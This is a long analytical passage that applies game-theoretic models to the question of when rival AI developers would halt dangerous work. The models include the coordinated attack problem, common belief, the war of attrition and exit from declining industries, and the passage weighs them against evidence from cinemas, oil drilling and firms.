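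The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when both generals know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that each delivered message adds at most one level to this chain.

AI developers can telephone each other, so lost messages are a minor worry. It is harder for each to know whether the other is convinced. Developer A can't be certain that developer B's board accepts an inspection report as genuine, or that B's board believes A's board accepts the report on B.

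Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows that the chain of confirmations can prevent agreement even when both sides will accept some risk, as people do in most decisions. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells the game with the two generals. The game works the same way for two developers with the payoffs of the assurance game, where each should halt if it thinks the other is more likely than not to halt.

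Suppose that a new training method has an 80 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that only A can tell. If the method is harmless, A runs on. If it is dangerous, A's computer sends B a warning, B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost. The reasoning then goes as follows:

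1. B receives nothing. Either the method is harmless (20 per cent) or it is dangerous and the warning was lost (10 per cent of 80, or 8 per cent). The chance that the method is harmless and A is running is therefore 20 in 28, or 71 per cent. B runs.
2. A sends the warning and hears nothing back. Either the warning was lost (10 per cent) or it arrived and B's confirmation was lost (10 per cent of 90, or 9 per cent). The chance that B received nothing, and is therefore running, is 10 in 19, or 53 per cent. A runs, although it knows that the method is dangerous.
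3. B receives the warning, confirms it and hears nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 53 per cent chance that its confirmation was lost, in which case A is running. B runs too.

Every later message leads to the same calculation, so neither developer halts, no matter how many confirmations arrive. More reliable messages don't help, because even if only one in a thousand went missing, the chance in the second and third steps would still be slightly over 50 per cent. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on the game, found that the result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

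The two sides would do far better with a single warning and no confirmations. A could halt as soon as it sent the warning, because B would have a 90 per cent chance of receiving it. Once warned, B would know that A was halting and would halt too. Both would therefore halt nine times in ten when the method was dangerous. A would expect a payoff of 3.6 from halting, compared with 2.8 from running while B followed the plan.

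Morris and Shin show that this arrangement is an equilibrium for the generals if the messenger is reliable enough, although never attacking is also an equilibrium. The arrangement works because one general acts before hearing back. A developer that has promised to halt only after confirmation has not agreed to do that.

A binding promise would also solve the problem. The chain of confirmations prevents a halt because A decides whether to halt after seeing which messages have arrived. If A had bound itself beforehand to halt whenever it found danger, it would have to halt even if a confirmation were missing, and B could rely on the first warning.

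Uncertain timing can prevent coordination just as lost messages can. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, either at once or after a short delay, but the generals have no common clock. Each general wants to be fairly sure that the other has already started. Whatever waiting times they choose, at least one of them would prefer to wait longer, so neither ever attacks. Developers can avoid this problem by naming a calendar date instead of promising to halt a certain number of days after receiving notice.

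### When high confidence can replace certainty

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) showed that the two sides can rely on something weaker than common knowledge, called *common p-belief*, where p is a probability such as 0.9. A fact is common 0.9-belief if both sides think it at least 90 per cent likely, both think it at least 90 per cent likely that both think so, and so on without end. In the example with a single warning, the danger becomes common 0.9-belief once the warning arrives, but in the example with endless confirmations it never becomes even common 0.5-belief.

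Morris and Shin explain that a *strict* equilibrium that works when everybody is certain of the payoffs also works when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. An equilibrium is strict if a side that switched alone would end up worse off. Joint halting is strict in the assurance game, where a developer that switches to running gets 3 instead of 4. It isn't strict in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that switches gets 5, so confidence in the rival doesn't help there.

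The confidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the generals' game, victory is worth 1 and a failed attack loses M, so a general should attack only if the chance that the other will attack is at least M/(M + 1). If M is 9, this threshold is 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the assurance game.

Confidence at each level of the chain is not enough, however. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) describes cases in which each side is confident of a fact, confident that the other is confident, and so on without end, yet the fact never becomes common p-belief. This can happen because a person can be confident of each of two things without being confident that both are true. Developers could therefore exchange a series of private assurances, each convincing by itself, and still lack the common p-belief they need.

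A public announcement works better than private messages. Halpern and Moses give the example of a father who tells a group of children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Every child may already be able to see this, but the announcement lets the muddy children work out that their own foreheads are muddy, because they all know that everybody heard it. Telling each child privately would not have helped. For the same reason, a joint announcement by two developers can achieve more than an exchange of letters, although it doesn't prove that either will keep its word.

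The number of options also matters. Monderer and Samet's result covers games with a limited set of choices, such as halting or running. Morris and Shin give an example with a continuous range of choices, where two friends choose a meeting place along a street. They prefer one end in dry weather and the other in wet weather, but one of them has only a forecast. If the forecast is even slightly unreliable, the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. This suggests developers may find it easier to coordinate on a plain halt than on a slowdown finely adjusted to the danger.

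Requiring confirmation can also make a developer wait for more certainty than its own interests require. Suppose A is 70 per cent confident that B will halt. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is 2.8 from halting and 2.4 from running, so it should halt. But if A has pledged to halt only on strong evidence, and takes that to mean 95 per cent confidence, it will run.

### The evidence threshold with several rivals

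If one rival can spoil a halt by continuing, a developer in the assurance game should halt only if the chance that *all* its rivals halt is above one half. When the rivals decide independently, this chance is the product of each rival's chance of halting, and it falls quickly as the number of rivals grows.

| Number of rivals | Chance that all halt, at 0.8 each | Confidence needed in each rival |
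|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

If a developer is 0.8 confident that each rival will halt, it should halt with three rivals but not with four. If running together is worth 2 instead of 1, the required chance that all rivals will halt rises to two-thirds, and the developer should not halt even with two rivals. If a pledge required 95 per cent confidence that all four rivals would halt, the developer would need nearly 99 per cent confidence in each.

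The rivals can do the same calculation. If five similar developers each have 0.8 confidence in each of their four rivals, none of them halts, and the 0.8 proves far too high. With four developers, each has only three rivals, so all of them halt and the 0.8 proves too low. A small change in the size of the group, or in how much its members trust each other, can therefore decide whether anybody halts.

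A developer can leave out rivals that are too far behind to spoil its halt. It should also ask whether the others decide independently. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared political obstacle prevents every rival from halting, and that otherwise each has an 8 in 9 chance of halting. Each rival's overall chance of halting is still 0.8, but the chance that all four halt rises from 0.41 to 0.56, which is enough.

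## Waiting for the rival to halt: the war of attrition

If two developers do only what their sequential pledges require, neither ever halts. But a developer that has pledged to halt second is still free to halt first. If continuing to race is harmful enough to them, one may decide that halting second is no longer worth the wait. The war of attrition models how long this takes.

### How long each side holds out

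The war of attrition is a model from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, considered two animals that display at each other, without fighting, until one retreats. The animal that stays longer wins a prize, such as a territory. For both animals, displaying longer uses more energy or further delays breeding.

No fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal stayed for exactly ten minutes, one that stayed for eleven would win every contest. If they all stayed so long that each lost more from displaying than half the prize was worth, an animal that left at once would do better. Maynard Smith found that in the stable pattern animals leave at random, with the same chance of leaving at each moment, so most contests are short and a few are very long. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish that fits this fairly well. The fish's contests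 varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, extended the model to any two-player contest in which moving first pays less the later it happens, and moving second pays more than moving first. Their general formula becomes simple when costs are constant. Let each month of waiting cost each developer c, and let the second mover end up V better off than the first. Over a short time dt, A pays c × dt to hold out. If B's concession rate is λ, B halts in that time with probability λ × dt, and A then gains V. A is equally willing to halt or to wait only if the two amounts match:

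c × dt = λ × dt × V, so λ = c/V.

If B's rate of halting were higher than c/V, A would certainly wait, and if it were lower, A would halt now. B's rate must therefore be exactly c/V for both sides to hold out while either might halt at any time. The same reasoning gives A the same rate. The first halt then arrives at a rate of 2c/V, or after V/(2c) months on average.

If c = 2 and V = 24, in the same invented units as the earlier payoff tables, each developer has roughly a one-in-twelve chance of halting in any month, and the first halt comes after 6 months on average. Half the time it comes within about 4 months, but in about one case in seven it takes more than a year. Because the monthly chance of halting never changes, two developers who have held out for a year should still expect to wait another 6 months for the first halt.

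Each developer loses 12 over six months of waiting, so together they lose 24, the whole prize. This is *dissipation*, the loss of a prize's value through delay or haste in competing for it. On average neither side gains anything by holding out, because each wins 24 half the time, which is worth 12, and loses 12 by waiting. Maynard Smith's animals also end up, on average, no better off than if they had retreated at once.

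Making the wait more painful doesn't reduce this waste. If c doubles to 4, the average wait falls to 3 months, but the two sides still lose 24 between them. Only a smaller prize reduces that total. A shorter wait does help the public, which also bears the danger of each month of racing.

When one side loses less by waiting, the formula oddly makes that side more likely to give way first. Suppose A loses 4 a month by waiting and B loses only 2. Each side's concession rate depends on the other's loss, so A's rate is 2/24 and B's is 4/24, and B gives way first two times in three. This follows from the requirement that both sides stay indifferent between waiting and giving way, and it is hard to believe as a forecast about real companies. The contest has other equilibria that do not require both sides to be indifferent.

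### When one side gives way at once

If A is certain that B will never halt first, A should halt immediately, because it would lose 2 a month by waiting and gain nothing. If A is about to halt, B loses nothing by refusing to. These choices form an equilibrium, as do the same choices with the roles reversed. The side that halts second gets its full 24, and neither side loses anything by waiting. Hendricks and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists whenever one side would rather halt first at the start than wait forever. They also find a range of intermediate cases, in which one side halts immediately with some probability and the constant rates apply if it doesn't.

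The theory does not determine which side gives way. Maynard Smith shows that any difference both sides can see may settle it, even one that has no bearing on who would win a long contest. In an experiment he describes, Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male avoided a fight and let the first keep the female. When Kummer repeated the experiment with the males' roles reversed and a different female, the male that had deferred before kept the female.

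AI developers differ visibly too, since one is usually ahead. A convention that the follower halts first, or that the leader does, would end the contest at once. But developers have no such convention, and each would favour one that makes the other halt first. Animals could acquire their conventions over many generations of similar contests, while developers may face this contest only once.

Contestants can't rely on announcements to learn how long a rival will stay. Maynard Smith considers a rule under which each contestant announces how long it will stay and the one with the shorter time retreats. Every contestant would then claim that it would stay forever. An honest announcement doesn't help the side that makes it, because a rival that hears a short time can outlast it.

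Differences between the sides may not bring a quick end. Earlier economists had studied two firms in a declining market that would get different sums for their assets, and concluded that one would leave at a predictable point, without a drawn-out contest. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) shows that other equilibria exist. In its example, one firm leaves with some probability each time the market falls to a certain level, while the other stays until the market falls further. AI developers also differ, and the danger they face also rises and falls with events, so a long contest between them remains possible.

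### The confirmation lag sets the prize

For an animal, the prize may be a territory. For a developer that has promised to halt second, V depends on whether it would keep its word. If it would break its promise, V is everything it gains by running alone for as long as the first mover stays halted. If it would keep its promise, it runs alone only until it has confirmed the first mover's halt, so V is only the lead it gains during the confirmation lag.

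For example, suppose each month of running alone puts the second mover 3 units further ahead of the first, and c is still 2.

| Confirmation lag | Prize (V) | Average wait for the first halt | Average time until both have halted | Combined cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 | 6 months | 14 months | 24 |
| 4 months | 12 | 3 months | 7 months | 12 |
| 1 month | 3 | 0.75 months | 1.75 months | 3 |

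Nobody has measured c or the value of a month's lead, so the specific numbers can't be relied on, but the proportions follow from the model. Halving the lag halves the prize, which halves the wait for the first halt. Faster confirmation therefore shortens the wait both before and after the first halt. Inspectors can't make either developer halt first, but they can reduce what it loses by doing so.

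The results in the table depend heavily on the second mover's reliability. Suppose the lag is one month, but each developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other would not follow, which would leave the first mover 60 worse off rather than 3. Going first is then 14.4 worse on average than going second, and the average wait rises from less than a month to 3.6 months. In this example, modest doubt about whether the rival will follow adds more delay than lengthening the lag from one month to four.

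The calculation also treats a month's lead as a one-time gain. If the halt froze the lead in place and the lead kept producing profit or military advantage, V would grow with the expected length of the halt. Waiting might then be worthwhile even with quick confirmation.

### What a halt saves the developer that makes it

The model assumes that a developer loses by waiting. A dangerous race may not meet this condition, because a developer that halts still bears the risk from its rival's systems. The loss from waiting, c, is only the part of the danger that the developer's own halt would remove, minus the earnings it would give up by halting.

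Suppose that each developer's work exposes both of them to expected harm worth 3 a month. A developer earns 1 a month while its rival is also running and 5 a month while running alone. The monthly results for A are:

| | A's earnings | Expected harm to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| A halts, B runs | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| A runs, B halts | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

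The race does A 6 units of harm a month, but if B keeps racing, A loses only 2 by waiting another month, since it gets −5 instead of the −3 it would get by halting. If B's work alone caused the full harm of 6, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, A would get −6 by halting alone and −5 by racing on, so neither developer would ever halt.

That conclusion changes if A can trust B to follow. With a 4-month lag, A loses 1 unit a month for 4 months by halting first. Once B halts too, A is 5 units a month better off than it would have been in the race. A believable promise to follow can therefore make halting first worthwhile even for a developer that would never halt alone. This is consistent with the model of Hendricks and colleagues, in which both sides can wait for ever in equilibrium only if neither prefers moving first at the outset to waiting to the end. The value of moving first includes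 everything the rival does afterwards. Where halting alone was already worthwhile, trusting B also gives A more reason not to delay, because each month of waiting postpones the joint halt and so loses A 5 units rather than 2.

In some contests, each side benefits from waiting at first. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, give the example of two shops with old stock that has become more expensive to replace. Each earns a margin while it keeps its old price, and may sell more if the other raises its price first. But the shop that raises its price last risks running out of stock and disappointing customers. In their model, this penalty for being last eventually limits the waiting. If both AI developers still profit from racing, rising danger may not lead either to halt until being the last to halt carries some penalty of its own.

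A war of attrition also requires that outlasting the rival be better than halting with it. In the table above, A gets 2 by running alone and 0 from a joint halt, so the condition is met. The assurance game doesn't meet it, so neither developer has a reason to hold out and their problem is coordination.

Coordination can turn into a war of attrition when the sides agree on the goal but not on the terms. Farrell and Simcoe describe this in organisations that set technical standards. Every firm may want a common standard, but each has a stake in its own technology, so they argue or hold out until one side gives in. Developers who all preferred a joint halt could likewise hold out for the capability threshold or inspection rules that suited them best.

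The model also treats a halt as final. Models of AI in which a developer can resume after a pause lead to different results.

### Rivals with hidden costs

So far each developer has known exactly how much the other loses by waiting. In practice, A doesn't know how much B fears a catastrophe or how badly B needs the revenue from its next model. A can learn about these from how long B waits. A developer that cares little about halting second halts early, so one that hasn't halted after a year probably cares a great deal.

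The rule for each developer is the same as before. It should halt when another month of waiting costs more than the chance of the rival's halting multiplied by the gain if it does. Suppose that waiting costs everybody 2 a month, but that V could be anything from 0 to 48 with equal likelihood, and each developer knows only its own V. If both follow the same rule, they hold out for these times:

| A developer's own V | How long it holds out | Rival's concession rate at that point, per month |
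|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 months | 0.17 |
| 24 | 4.6 months | 0.08 |
| 36 | 15 months | 0.06 |
| 45 | 44 months | 0.04 |

The average V is still 24, but the first halt now comes after 4 months on average rather than 6. The two sides spend 16 between them, half of the prize's average value of 32 to the developer that wins it. They therefore waste less under private information in this example. The chance that either side halts in the next month also falls as the contest goes on, whereas with known costs it never changes.

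Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, modeled a war of attrition between two firms in a market that might support only one. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and it grows more pessimistic about outlasting the other as time passes. Takahashi later adapted the model to American cinemas. Private information alone does not determine who gives way, because it generally leaves a range of equilibria in which two similar contestants behave very differently (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985).

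Fudenberg and Tirole obtained a single equilibrium by adding a chance that a firm's costs are so low that it would stay whatever its rival did. This rules out the equilibrium in which A halts at once because it expects B never to halt. If A were still running a moment later, B would have to conclude that A is one of the firms that never leave, and B should give up. An ordinary A can foresee this and would wait the extra moment. The same reasoning rules out the equilibrium in which B halts at once.

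### A reputation for never yielding

A side may also refuse to move because it is stubborn or wants to appear so. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two people dividing a sum of money, each of whom might be a stubborn type who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Ordinary bargainers imitate the stubborn ones, because the first to show flexibility ends up conceding. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer observed the same imitation among laboratory subjects.

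Flexible bargainers can't imitate stubborn ones indefinitely. They concede at a steady rate, so anyone still holding out looks more and more likely to be stubborn. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. If B became certain about A while B itself might still be flexible, a flexible B would concede at once. A would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so the steady rates would no longer hold.

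A small difference in reputation can then decide the contest on the first day. Suppose each developer gives way at the earlier rate of one-twelfth a month, and the chance of being stubborn is 10 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B. Without a halt at the start, A would have to hold out for about 28 months before B was certain that it was stubborn, while B would have to hold out for about 36 months to convince A. B makes up the difference by halting at the very start with a probability of one half. If B doesn't halt then, the chance that it is stubborn doubles to 10 per cent, the same as A's. If B's initial chance of being stubborn were 1 per cent instead of 5, it would halt at the start nine times in ten.

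A sequential pledge can build this kind of reputation, whether or not the developer intends it. A company that says it will stop only after its rival is confirmed to have halted sounds unable to go first, and so does a government that makes its pause depend on China's. In Abreu and Gul's model, this posture helps the side that adopts it, as long as the other side looks more flexible. A developer that is privately willing to go first therefore has a reason to hide that willingness.

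The danger is that both sides turn a posture of refusing to halt first into a real commitment. With a 10 per cent chance of stubbornness on each side, there is a 1 per cent chance that both are stubborn and nobody ever halts. If each company's board or each country's parliament passed a rule against halting first, that outcome would be certain. Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as the chance of real stubbornness falls to zero, so a pledge that visibly allowed halting first could shorten the wait even if neither side used that option.

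### More than two developers

A third or fourth developer lengthens the wait if everyone is hoping that someone else will go first. Suppose one halt is enough to make the others follow. Each developer is then willing to wait if the others halt at a combined rate of c/V, so each one's own rate is lower when there are more developers. With c = 2 and V = 24, the average wait for the first halt is 6 months with two developers, 8 with three and 9.6 with five. As the number of developers grows, the average approaches but never exceeds 12 months.

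If one halt is not enough, the result depends on whether a developer keeps incurring losses after it stops. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, analysed contests in which some number of firms must quit before the rest can share the prizes, and each firm knows only how much it values a prize itself. An example would be five developers competing to be the last one running.

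**If a developer's costs end when it halts**, the three developers with the least to gain halt immediately and the other two continue. While more than two remain, the one with the least to gain has no reason to wait, because even if a rival left, it would still be the next to go. It saves money by leaving now. Firms leave a market that has room for only one in the same way.

**Costs continue until the contest is over.** In Klemperer and Bulow's example, firms compete to set a technical standard, and all of them lose money until the industry settles on one, even those that have already abandoned their own proposals. Giving up therefore only helps to end the contest sooner. The quick exits disappear, and when each firm gives up does not depend on how many others have to give up or on what they do.

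AI developers fall between the two cases. A developer that halts no longer pays for training larger models, but it is still exposed to the shared hazard until the others stop. The larger that hazard is compared with the private costs of racing, the less reason weaker developers have to halt early. If private costs dominate, several companies might announce halts in quick succession while the two with the most to gain keep going. The early halts would then be weak evidence about whether those two were close to stopping.

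### Who should bear the burden of going first

Economists treat an action by one side that benefits everybody as the supply of a *public good*. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, modelled a group in which everyone wants a public good that any one member could provide, but nobody knows how much the others would give up by providing it. Members wait longer the more they would give up, so the one that would give up least eventually acts first. If the same holds for AI, the first developer to halt should be the one that gives up least by halting, though only after a delay that harms everybody.

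A known end date can remove the delay if each developer's loss from halting first is also known. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) showed this in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* by reasoning backwards from the end. Suppose a treaty will end the race in 24 months anyway. Until then, a halt by either developer would be worth 5 a month to each, but A would lose 20 by going first and B would lose 30. B needs at least 6 months of benefit to recover its loss, so it will never go first after month 18. A needs only 4, so it would still be willing to go first until month 20. From month 18, A knows that B won't go first, so A halts. Shortly before month 18, B prefers to wait for A, so A gains nothing by waiting and halts then too. The same argument applies at every earlier date, so A halts on the first day.

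If the candidates are otherwise alike, the volunteer in their model is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one who will enjoy the benefit longest. The argument fails if A can persuade B that halting would cost A 40 rather than 20. Since developers know little about each other's costs and have a reason to exaggerate their own, Bliss and Nalebuff's slower contest is probably the better guide.

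Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, applied the model to governments that run large deficits long after everyone agrees they must stop. Each social group waits for another to accept the higher taxes. In the autumn of 1922, France's finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. Conservatives wanted indirect taxes instead, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted a levy on capital. Together they blocked the plan. Nothing was done for the next eighteen months, while inflation rose and capital fled the country. Raymond Poincaré's successful programme of 1926 closely resembled his own plan of 1924. In a war of attrition, the losses from waiting can alone make a side accept terms it has already refused.

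Alesina and Drazen find that the more unequally a reform's burden is divided, the later the reform comes on average. The side that holds out longer gains the difference between the heavy share and the light one. Suppose a halt places a total burden of 48 on two developers. If the first to halt bears three-quarters of it, the difference is 24 and the average wait is 6 months. If the first to halt bears 60 per cent, the difference is 9.6 and the average wait falls to 2.4 months.

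They also find that reform comes later in countries that have adapted to inflation. Partial safety measures could similarly delay a halt in an AI race by making each month of racing more bearable. In the earlier example, halting alone spared a developer 3 units of expected harm a month and cost it 1 in earnings, so c was 2. If better safeguards halved the harm, c would fall to 0.5. With V still at 24, the average wait for the first halt would rise from 6 months to 24, and the total harm expected during the wait would double. Alesina and Drazen find, however, that partial attempts to control a deficit can either hasten or delay the full reform.

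## Evidence on delay: firms in declining markets and laboratory games

The American bookseller Borders began losing money in 2006 and went bankrupt in 2011. It had 528 superstores in 2005 and still had 511 in 2009. Online shops were taking customers from both Borders and its main rival, Barnes & Noble. If either chain closed, the other could expect to gain many of its customers. Takahashi suggests that the two chains were trying to outlast each other.

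Economists can test the war of attrition on real firms in shrinking markets, because waiting costs money, a firm does better if its rival leaves first, and there is usually a record of who closed and when. They have to infer what each firm knew and expected, whereas in laboratory experiments they can set this in advance.

### Which firm closes first

The attrition formula does not convincingly predict who gives way first. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) reached a firmer prediction that, in declining industries, the largest firm leaves first if unit costs are equal.

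Suppose a large firm has 4 units of capacity and a small one has 2, and each unit costs 2 a year to keep open. The price equals demand minus the capacity in use. Demand starts at 10 and falls by 1 a year. If both firms stay open, they cover their costs until year 2. The large firm alone could cover its costs until year 4, and the small firm alone until year 6.

Both firms know that the large one will close by year 4 even if it has the market to itself. The small firm would then have two profitable years left, so shortly before year 4 it is willing to bear some losses. The large firm therefore gains nothing by staying until year 4 and closes a little earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date back to year 2, when the two firms begin to lose money, so the large firm closes then.

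Firms can also shrink without closing. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990), the large firm cuts capacity first and continues until it is no bigger than its rival. It gains more from a cut because the higher price applies to more remaining sales. Large firms may have lower unit costs, which can reverse the order, but the numerical examples in the 1985 paper suggest that the cost advantage might have to be surprisingly big.

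Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, tested these ideas on 30 chemical products and found some support for both size and cost. Small plants closed at higher rates, and most firms that left were small, as expected if small plants cost more to run. Among plants of equal size, however, large firms with several plants were more likely to close theirs. An owner with other plants keeps part of the benefit of closing one, while for a single-plant owner all of the benefit goes to competitors.

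Ownership mattered in another way in British steel castings, where demand fell by 42 per cent between 1975 and 1981. Baden-Fuller (1989), in *Exit from Declining Industries and the Case of Steel Castings*, studied plant closures from 1979 to 1983 and found evidence that a firm with no other business finds it harder to close an unprofitable plant, because its owners, managers and creditors have conflicting interests. The plants that closed may therefore not have been the ones that should have closed.

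The prediction about size does not carry over well to AI, because it depends on a foreseeable date after which the large firm would lose money even without a rival. A leading developer in a growing market faces no such date. Uncertainty also weakens the prediction. Décamps and colleagues describe a model by Pauli Murto in which future market conditions are uncertain and the firm that seems better able to hold out may leave first.

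The findings on ownership are more useful. Google could halt work on stronger models and still have its search and advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on their models, so their investors and managers may resist a halt more strongly. Lieberman's result also suggests looking at how much of a halt's benefit goes to the side that halts. A government is responsible for a whole population exposed to the shared hazard, so it has more reason than a company to halt first, unless it expects a military rival to exploit the halt.

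### American cinemas after television

The share of American households with a television rose from less than one in ten in 1950 to almost nine in ten by 1960, and cinema attendance collapsed. Most cinemas had a single screen and costs that barely changed with the size of the audience, so an owner could not shrink the business gradually and had to bear the losses or close. Each owner could see how busy a rival cinema was, but not its rent or its profits on popcorn.

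Takahashi used yearbooks listing every cinema in the country to follow 9,768 of them, in 2,606 counties, from 1949 to 1955. Nearly 19 per cent closed. The study treats each county as a separate contest and leaves out those with more than ten cinemas. Fudenberg and Tirole had modelled two firms that don't know each other's costs, and Takahashi extends their model to more than two. In this model, the owner with the most to gain by closing closes first, and the others then reconsider how long to stay.

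Counties with one cinema show how television affected closures when there was no rival to outlast. The number of cinemas that each county supported in 1949 helps show how much competitors reduced one another's profits. From both, Takahashi could estimate when cinemas with rivals would have closed if none had waited for the others to close first. The share that closed in the first few years helped Takahashi estimate how much they did wait.

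Takahashi compared the estimated closing dates with two hypothetical cases. In one, owners know each other's costs, and each closes as soon as staying open pays less than closing. In the other, a regulator picks the closing dates that maximise the cinemas' combined profit. On average, cinemas closed 2.7 years later than the regulator would have chosen. This figure appears in both the 2013 draft and the version published in 2015. The table divides the delay by cause, using the draft because it gives more detail.

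| | All markets | Markets with two cinemas |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from rivalry | 2.58 years | 2.22 years |
| Delay from private information | 0.10 years | 0.15 years |
| Delay from private information if demand had not fallen | 1.06 years | 1.84 years |

Rivalry accounts for 96 per cent of the average delay. This part is the difference between the two imaginary cases, and it arises because owners ignore the customers that their closing would send to other cinemas. In neither case does an owner stay open at a loss in the hope that a rival will give up, so this part is not a war of attrition in the strict sense. Only the delay from private information, about five weeks on average, comes from owners bearing losses to outlast a rival.

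Even the five-week estimate depends heavily on the model. The yearbooks are annual, and the 1953 edition has no list of cinemas, so nobody could observe such a short delay directly. The model also treats the cinemas in a county as identical apart from their hidden costs. It predicted the exact number of closures in 83 per cent of counties with one cinema, 59 per cent of those with two or three, and 23 per cent of those with more than five.

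The larger part of the delay has a close parallel in AI. A developer that halts reduces the hazard for everyone but counts only its own share of the benefit. It may therefore continue long after a joint halt would be better for all developers. Even exact knowledge of what rivals stand to lose would not remove this kind of delay. An agreement or a regulator might, because the decision to halt could then reflect the benefit to all sides.

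Takahashi points out that late cinema closures did not necessarily harm society, since audiences had more cinemas to choose from. Late halts in AI, by contrast, would expose the public to more danger. Cinemas in the model also close for good, whereas an AI developer can resume work. A developer therefore gives up less by halting first, but its rival has more reason to doubt that the halt will last.

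When Takahashi simulated constant demand (last row of the table), the delay from private information in markets with two cinemas rose from about eight weeks to 22 months. Falling demand had kept the contests short by raising the cost of staying and reducing the survivor's profits. AI revenue is growing, which should lengthen the wait, but the danger of racing may be growing too, which should shorten it. The cinema data can't show which effect is stronger.

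Private information caused the longest delays in markets with two cinemas, where each owner had the best chance of being the last one left and the most to gain from it. A contest between two leading developers, or between the United States and China, is closer to that case than to a crowded market.

Other research studies capacity cuts rather than closures. Takahashi describes a 2010 study in which Masato Nishiwaki estimated such a model for the Japanese cement industry and used it to assess how blocking a merger would have affected social welfare. The model leaves out learning about rivals' hidden costs and focuses on the sales that firms take from each other. A merger changes the incentive to cut capacity because one owner then counts the gains at both firms' plants. Similar reasoning applies to OpenAI's charter, since a company that joins a rival no longer gains by outlasting it, but competing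 governments cannot merge.

### Oil companies waiting for a neighbour to drill

Firms may also wait for a rival to act first in order to learn from the result. Hendricks and Porter, in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases that the US government sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1979. A company that bought a lease had to begin exploring within five years or lose it. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and about half of the explored leases produced nothing worth selling. Neighbouring leases often had similar geology, so each company could save money by letting another drill first.

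Hendricks and Porter estimated how quickly two companies with neighbouring leases should drill if both were indifferent between drilling and waiting. A typical drilled lease was worth $3.65 million, so at an interest rate of 1 per cent a quarter, waiting three months cost about $36,500. Seeing the neighbour's result first was worth about $750,000, which is the cost of a well times the 50 per cent chance that it would be dry. Dividing the cost of waiting by this gain, as in the attrition formula, gives each company about a 5 per cent chance of drilling in any quarter. The chance that neither drills until the final quarter, when both do, is then roughly 15 per cent.

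The records broadly fit this pattern. The table covers areas where the government sold more than 20 leases in the same year.

| Year of the lease | Leases not yet drilled | Drilled that year | Share drilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 895 | 286 | 32% |
| 2 | 609 | 139 | 23% |
| 3 | 470 | 70 | 15% |
| 4 | 400 | 66 | 17% |
| 5 | 334 | 100 | 30% |

A rate of 5 per cent a quarter comes to about 19 per cent a year, close to the shares in the middle three years. The match is rough, since the estimate assumes two similar neighbours and some of the remaining leases were not worth drilling. The drilling rate declined early on because companies drilled their most promising leases first. That doesn't explain why it rose in the final year, when the leases they drilled were significantly poorer. Across the whole sample, the rate peaked in the twentieth and last quarter.

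Changing oil prices are an unlikely cause, because real prices hardly moved for most of the period. The pattern also doesn't look like a coordinated plan, because a single company that owned two neighbouring leases would have drilled one, looked at the result and decided about the other within two quarters.

Companies never explored 24 per cent of the leases. The simple model predicts almost the same share. In that model, the first of two neighbours finds nothing half the time and the second then does not drill, so one lease in four remains undrilled. The deadline therefore led some companies to drill and others to abandon leases that had cost them millions.

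The oil companies in the Gulf rushed to act just before their deadline, whereas Bilodeau and Slivinski's theory of volunteering predicts immediate action. That theory assumes that each side knows the other's losses, and the oil companies probably didn't know each other's. A deadline for an AI halt might likewise bring little action until it was close.

Oil companies' rush to drill at the deadline was wasteful, because two neighbours who drilled at the same time learned nothing from each other. A rush to halt at a deadline could be useful for AI developers, since neither would have to halt first if both halted together. But oil companies that missed the deadline automatically lost their leases, while most announced dates for a halt would carry no automatic penalty.

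Some evidence suggests that small groups did better. Drilling ended before the fifth year in about 65 per cent of areas where the government had sold ten or fewer leases, and Hendricks and Porter suggest that the companies in those areas may have coordinated. There are also few leading AI developers. However, even if nobody coordinates, an area with three leases is less likely to have a well drilled in the final year than an area with thirty.

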